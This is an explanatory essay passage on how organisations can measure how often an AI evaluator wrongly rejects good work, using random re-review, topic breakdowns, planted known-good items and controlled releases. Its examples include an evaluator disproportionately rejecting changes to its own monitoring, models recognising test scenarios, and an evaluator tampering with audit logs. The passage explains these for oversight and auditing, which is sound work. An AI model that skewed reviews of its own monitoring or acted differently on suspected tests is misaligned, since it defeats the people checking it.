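Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, could test such estimates because a lender had approved some loans at random. They found that reject inference had only "modest potential" to improve credit scoring. Testing models only on accepted applicants had made them look better than they were, and correcting this helped more. They estimate that using the corrected evaluation to choose how many applicants to accept would raise profit by about 8%.

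### Reviewing a sample of rejections

An organisation with an AI evaluator can often check for false rejections rather than estimate them, because it still has the rejected work and can ask someone to judge it. The reviewers should get a random sample of rejections without the evaluator's verdict or reasons. The sample needs to include some accepted work, or the reviewers will know that the evaluator rejected everything they are judging.

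Suppose reviewers examine 200 of the 1,000 rejections and judge 30 to be good. Then about 15% of rejections are false, with a 95% interval of roughly 11% to 21%. Across all 1,000, that is about 150 pieces of good work. If nearly all of the 19,000 accepted submissions were good, the false rejection rate is

150 / (19,000 + 150) ≈ 0.8%.

The sampling interval puts this rate between about 0.6% and 1.1%. The estimate barely depends on the assumption about accepted work, since it would still be about 0.8% if 5% of that work were bad.

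Meta's figures follow the same pattern. According to Meta's *Precision* (2025), the company estimates precision, the share of its removals that were correct, by having people relabel a sample. It sometimes uses two reviewers for each item, with a third to settle disagreements. Precision on Facebook averaged about 91% at the end of the first half of 2026, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), so roughly one removal in eleven was a mistake. Yet Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) puts mistaken removals at less than 0.1% of everything people posted on Facebook and Instagram.

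Regular measurement also reveals sudden changes. Meta disclosed in its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that a bug had briefly more than doubled the number of wrongful removals in late 2025.

Reviewers' own mistakes can distort the estimate badly when most rejections are deserved. Let *o* be the share of rejections that reviewers judge good, *g* the share of good work they recognise as good and *a* the share of bad work they wrongly pass. The true share of false rejections is

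*t* = (*o* − *a*) / (*g* − *a*).

If reviewers judge 15% of a sample of rejected work to be good, the true share may be lower, because reviewers also make mistakes. If they recognise 90% of good work but pass 10% of bad work, the true share is about 6%. If they pass 15% of bad work, the evaluator may have made no false rejections. Having two people judge some of the items independently shows how often they disagree, though some disagreements will be about the standard itself rather than whether the work meets it.

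### Looking for patterns by topic and author

An overall rate can hide the kind of selection described at the start of this section. The invented breakdown below has the same totals as the previous example, but the mistakes are concentrated in changes to the evaluator's own monitoring.

| Kind of change | Good changes submitted | Wrongly rejected | False rejection rate | Rejections in sample | Judged good |
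|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | 200 | 60 | 30% | 14 | 12 |
| Everything else | 18,950 | 90 | 0.5% | 186 | 18 |
| Total | 19,150 | 150 | 0.8% | 200 | 30 |

A manager who saw only the bottom row would have no reason to worry. Someone has to separate the two groups in the sample to see that 12 of 14 monitoring rejections were mistaken, compared with 18 of 186 others. With a rarer category, the sample might include only one or two cases. It is safer to review every rejection in a few sensitive categories and sample the rest.

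Meta measures precision separately for each type of violation and then adds up the estimated mistakes, because one overall figure would mostly reflect spam. Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) explains that the company removes hundreds of millions of items of spam from Facebook each quarter but fewer than 10 million for violence and incitement.

Different rejection rates do not prove bias, because one group of authors may submit worse work. A fair comparison covers only work that blind reviewers judged good. In the Flowers case, the Supreme Court also had evidence beyond the count of dismissals. JURIST's *US Supreme Court holds racial bias in jury selection unconstitutional* (2019) reports that at the sixth trial, the prosecution asked the Black prospective jurors it dismissed an average of 29 questions each, and the seated white jurors an average of one. Justice Thomas dissented and saw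 no evidence of purposeful discrimination. Even a very lopsided count may therefore not settle intent, but an organisation can correct a skewed evaluator without settling that question.

Teams that compare many topics will also find false patterns. At the usual 5% significance level, about five of 100 topics would look unusual by chance, so a team should recheck any suspicious topic on new rejections.

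Bias towards particular authors is easier to prevent than bias against topics. *Prestige over merit* (2025), an audit of language models as peer reviewers, points out that developers can verifiably hide an author's identity because the model sees only the text it receives. It argues that this should work better than telling the model to be fair. But the writing style remains, so hiding the name may do little about a model's preference for text written by models in its own family. The topic can't be hidden this way, because a code reviewer has to see what a change does, including whether it affects monitoring.

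### Planting work known to be good

An auditor can also test for false rejections by submitting work already known to be good and treating any rejection by the evaluator as an alarm. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) recommends a similar test for false acceptances, which is to plant cases that should raise an alarm if the evaluator accepts them.

Planted items are a poor way to measure a low overall rate of false rejections. An evaluator that wrongly rejects 0.8% of good work has a 45% chance of accepting all 100 planted items. Planted items are much better for exposing a concentrated problem. If the evaluator wrongly rejects 30% of good monitoring changes, the chance that it accepts all 20 planted changes is less than 0.1%.

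Peters and Ceci tried something similar on human reviewers. They took 12 published psychology articles, replaced the authors' names and institutions with invented ones, and resubmitted them to the journals that had published them. Editors or reviewers recognised three. The journals rejected eight of the other nine, often citing serious flaws in method. *Barriers to Scientific Contributions* (2022) argues that bias against unknown authors and institutions best explains the rejections. If so, the disguise itself changed the result. Some of the articles may also not have deserved publication originally, since the journals rejected 80% of submissions and may have chosen partly by luck. An auditor therefore needs better evidence of quality than an earlier acceptance, such as months of trouble-free use in the case of code.

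An AI evaluator may recognise planted items too. In tests by Souly and colleagues, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 26.5% of cases without reasoning and 36.3% with it. The Opus 4.5 preview did so in 12.7% and 17.1%. When the researchers copied ordinary coding tasks into a realistic simulation, the models could barely distinguish them from real use, but the sabotage scenarios remained recognisable, often because the tasks were unusually sensitive. Planted changes to monitoring might arouse the same suspicion, but so might real ones, and then the evaluator couldn't reliably treat the two differently.

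Re-reviewing actual rejections avoids this difficulty because the evaluator has already given its verdict. The sample should come from a log that the evaluator can't alter. A person should review changes to that log so that the evaluator can't block repairs to the records used to check it.

### Letting some rejected work through

The most direct way to learn what would have happened to rejected work is to let some of it through. Manapat explains the method with invented figures for a million payments. A model gives 100,000 of them a high risk score and would normally block them all, but the company allows a random 5%. Of these 5,000 payments, 4,000 turn out to be fraudulent and 1,000 legitimate. Since the sample is one in 20, blocking all the high-scoring payments would have stopped about 80,000 frauds and 20,000 legitimate payments. Another 890,000 legitimate payments had low scores, so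 the false rejection rate is 20,000 out of 910,000, or about 2.2%.

Gaining this knowledge means letting 4,000 frauds through. Manapat suggests reducing that number by releasing more of the payments that score near the threshold, where the model is least certain, and almost none of those with the highest scores. Each released payment is then weighted by one divided by its chance of release, so a payment with a 20% chance counts as five. This makes the estimate less certain at high scores, where one unusual payment might count as a thousand. Lenders face the same trade-off. *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) uses data from a German company that granted 1,967 loans without scoring the applicants. Their default rate was 1.7 times that of applicants accepted in the normal way.

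Comparing two evaluators of different strictness can provide some of the same information. D'Amour explains a result by Ben-Michael and colleagues that applies when cases are randomly assigned to one of two decision systems. Suppose each receives 10,000 submissions. The strict one accepts 9,200, of which 100 prove bad, and the lenient one accepts 9,700, of which 150 prove bad. The lenient evaluator has therefore accepted 9,550 good submissions and the strict one 9,100. Random assignment gives both about the same number of good submissions, so the strict evaluator has wrongly rejected about 450 more good submissions and stopped about 50 more bad ones. Its extra strictness is worthwhile only if a false acceptance does more than nine times as much harm as a false rejection. The comparison can't measure how much good work both evaluators reject, and it depends on bad work being discovered after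 acceptance.

Releasing rejected work is unacceptable if a single mistake could do severe harm. A payments company can set a monthly budget for fraud, but nobody should answer 5% of blocked requests for help with a biological weapon to find out how many came from honest researchers. Developers can sometimes run rejected code in a sandbox instead to see whether it works, and experts can read a blocked request without answering it, but neither method reliably shows what a stranger intended to do with an answer. False rejection rates will therefore remain most uncertain for the most dangerous requests, which developers also have the strongest reason to reject.
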